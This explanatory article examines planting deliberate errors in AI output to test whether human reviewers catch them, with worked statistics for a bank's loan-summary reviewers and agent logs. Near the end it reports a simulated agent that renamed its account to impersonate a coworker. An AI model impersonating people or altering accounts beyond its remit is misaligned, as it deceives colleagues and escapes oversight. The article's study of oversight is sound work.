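Leigh Coney, a consultant at WorkWise Solutions, recommends that companies periodically inject errors into AI output, record whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. He is concerned about complacency and thinks experienced people approve AI output quickly because it has the structure and tone they expect of good work.

When the financial software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety arrangements, 34% chose automation bias, the most common answer. But American Banker describes no bank that has planted errors, and reports no results from Coney's method.

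Anonymous results reduce the danger of surveillance and give people less reason to game the score. But a manager can't send an anonymous reviewer for a break, which is the response Mitchell and colleagues have in mind. Software could instead suggest the break to the reviewer privately and give the manager only team totals. Team totals also accumulate faster than individual results. Ten reviewers who each see four planted errors a day produce 100 responses in two and a half days, while one reviewer needs five working weeks.

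Coney would also ask reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an item, and treat high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency. Accuracy is hard to measure on ordinary items because nobody has marked their errors, but an employer can measure it exactly on planted errors.

Checking can already take far longer than the AI's own work. In Hall's example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. An invented case of that kind would waste 11 hours of a reviewer's time, but an error planted in genuine documents would waste much less, because the reviewer has to check the rest of them anyway.

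### Finding errors without rejecting good work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for human oversight that helps show how much of that oversight planted errors can test. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. People can take over when the AI fails, spot bad output and decide whether to override it, or work so well with the AI that the pair outperforms either alone.

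Planted errors test whether people spot bad output. According to Gaube and colleagues, success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available remedies work. A reviewer's score on planted errors reflects only the first two, because the employer removes those errors whatever the reviewer does. A reviewer could therefore catch every planted error in a company where nobody acts on the reviewer's reports.

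To outperform the AI alone, people must also leave its correct output unchanged. Langer had already analysed oversight using signal detection theory, in a paper with Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker. In those terms, a canary score is only a hit rate, so the employer also needs the false alarm rate.

The framework also distinguishes people who watch individual outputs as they appear from people who look for patterns over days or weeks. Canary results are more useful to the second group because a single response reveals little.

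### How a scheme could work

The proposals leave most practical details open. Suppose a bank employs ten people to check an AI system's short summaries of loan applications, and each person checks 200 a day.

The bank's software would choose 2% of the summaries at random, so that reviewers couldn't predict planted errors from the time of day or the type of loan. The bank might want to leave out urgent applications, where a mix-up would do the most harm, but reviewers could then learn that urgent summaries never contain a planted error. Somebody also has to check each chosen summary for genuine mistakes. Otherwise a reviewer might flag a real error and get credit for finding the planted one. Asking reviewers to mark exactly where the error is solves most of this problem.

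Test errors are much harder to create for summaries than for baggage screening. A stored image of a gun fits thousands of bags, but a false statement about one applicant's income fits only that applicant's summary, so the bank cannot draw on a fixed library. If each error takes 15 minutes to write and check, ten reviewers who each see four a day need 1,000 new errors every 25 days, or 250 hours of work, which is more than a full-time job. The bank could avoid most of this work by showing each altered summary to all ten reviewers, but then colleagues could warn one another, as the Italian guards did.

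AI output is also open-ended. A summary can contain a wrong number, leave out a debt, or draw an unsupported conclusion, and people find some of these mistakes much more easily than others. In a test by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of subtler errors. If a company planted only the first kind while its AI made both kinds equally often, reviewers with the same detection rates would catch 82% of the planted errors and about 57% of the real ones.

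The bank should therefore find out what mistakes its AI makes and plant them in similar proportions. Coney's suggested audits of errors that reviewers missed would supply some examples. Reusing old mistakes is the easiest way to make planted errors realistic, but an archive contains only the mistakes that somebody eventually found, so the planted errors will tend to be easier to spot than the ones nobody has noticed.

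Testing reviewers of agents' work requires a different kind of planted error from testing reviewers of summaries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original mistake occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. It was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact, which the agents then built on. A wrong digit inserted into the final report would resemble few of these failures. Changing an early step and letting the agent continue from there would be more realistic, because everything afterwards would be consistent with the mistake.

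In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A planted error should leave such evidence for the reviewer to find, because an employer learns nothing about a reviewer who misses an error that nobody could have detected. The percentages are only a rough guide for an employer, because Wang and colleagues looked only at runs that failed, mostly on test questions, and used an AI system to classify the mistakes.

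The software shows the reviewer the altered summary and stores the original separately. The two should have the same formatting, editing history and confidence score. A different "last edited" time could reveal the planted error, just as a pale halo could reveal a fake gun in an X-ray image.

A request for permission is easier to fake than a document. If an agent normally asks before it deletes files, the software can display a fake request to delete the wrong folder and delete nothing even if the reviewer approves. The reviewer has two choices, to approve or refuse, like a screener deciding whether to press the button.

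For each planted error, the software would record its type and position, the reviewer's answer, and the time taken. The bank should keep these answers out of any data that developers use to improve the AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approvals. Rejecting a planted error would make the AI look worse than it was, and accepting one would teach the AI to make that error.

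The bank would tell its staff in advance that the scheme exists, roughly how many errors it plants, and who can see the results. It would also reveal each planted error to the reviewer as soon as they had answered, whether or not they had caught it. This would help reviewers learn and keep them from blaming the AI for mistakes it did not make.

### Keeping planted errors out of finished work

Unlike a fake gun, a planted error in a summary could reach a loan officer and lead the officer to refuse someone a mortgage. If each of the ten reviewers sees 100 planted errors in 25 days and misses 20, the team misses 200. If the software fails to restore the original once in every 1,000 misses, one false summary would go out about every 125 working days. The same team might let through several dozen real errors every 25 days, so the planted ones would add very little. But the bank would have written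 the planted errors itself, and a customer refused a loan because of one would have good reason to sue.

In the safest design, the software always sends out the original, not the altered copy, whatever the reviewer answers. But the reviewer may also have found genuine mistakes in the altered copy, so the software must transfer those corrections to the original or ask the reviewer to check the original too. Screeners inspect a bag again after finding a fake for a similar reason.

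This protects the official version, but a reviewer can still spread a false figure from the altered one by copying it into an email or phoning the applicant about it. The message should therefore appear as soon as the reviewer answers, and the software could block copying until then.

Letting an agent continue from a planted mistake is riskier, because its actions can affect other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account name. An employer who planted a mistake like this would have to run the agent in a copy of its working environment, where it could not reach real accounts or people.

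### What 100 planted errors can show

If 2% of the 200 items a reviewer checks each day contain planted errors, the reviewer sees 100 planted errors in 25 days, along with 4,900 ordinary items. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of the planted errors. The 95% interval for the true detection rate is then about 71% to 87%. If the reviewer also flagged 18 real errors in that time, the error seeding formula gives an estimate of 18/0.8, or 22.5 real errors, of which the reviewer missed four or five.

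| Detection rate for real errors | Estimated real errors | Estimated escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 87%, top of the interval | 21 | 3 |
| 80%, same as for planted errors | 22 or 23 | 4 or 5 |
| 71%, bottom of the interval | 25 | 7 |
| 60%, if real errors are harder to find | 30 | 12 |

Chance also affects how many of the few real errors the reviewer catches, so even with perfectly realistic planted errors, the reviewer could easily miss anywhere from one to ten real ones.

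The last row of the table is more worrying because planting more errors does not help. With 1,000 planted errors, the interval would shrink to between 77% and 82%, and the bank would be more confident in the wrong answer. It could discover the problem by having an auditor carefully recheck a random sample of the items that reviewers had passed. In a sample of 5,000 items from the whole team of ten, an auditor who missed nothing would find about 5 real errors if reviewers caught 80% of them and about 13 if they caught 60%. The audit would take one person about 25 days at the reviewers' usual speed, and longer if the auditor had to be more thorough than the reviewers.

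The bank also needs to count wrongful flags, so somebody has to examine every item a reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 planted errors in 25 days and wrongly flags 2% of the correct items, or about 98. In the next 25 days the reviewer catches 90 planted errors but wrongly flags 10% of the correct items, or about 490. The hit rate has risen, but sensitivity has fallen from a d′ of about 2.9 to about 2.6, and the bank has to resolve nearly 400 more false alarms.

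Four planted errors a day are too few to reveal a drop in a reviewer's detection rate that lasts an afternoon or even a week. If the true rate fell from 80% to 60%, the bank would need about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it, or about 20 working days on each side, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 planted errors, or nearly 15 weeks' worth, on each side. To catch tired reviewers the same day, an employer would have to plant many more errors or combine the results with other signs, such as how quickly reviewers approve items.

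### Testing the proposals

The ICO, Mitchell and colleagues, and Coney give advice but do not report testing it. The experiments by Beck and colleagues and the Berlin group are the closest tests, but none kept planting errors in people's everyday work.

A fair trial would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without planted errors and compare how many real errors each group missed. This should be easier than at an airport, because AI systems make mistakes far more often than real bombs appear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 360 real errors in each group. If the AI were wrong in 5% of items, auditors would have to check about 7,100 items per group to find that many, which would take one person about 36 days at 200 items a day. At an error rate of 0.5%, they would have to check about 71,000 items per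 group, which would take nearly a year and a half. The trial would therefore need ten times as much auditing for the more reliable AI, where reviewers have the least to find and planted errors might help most.
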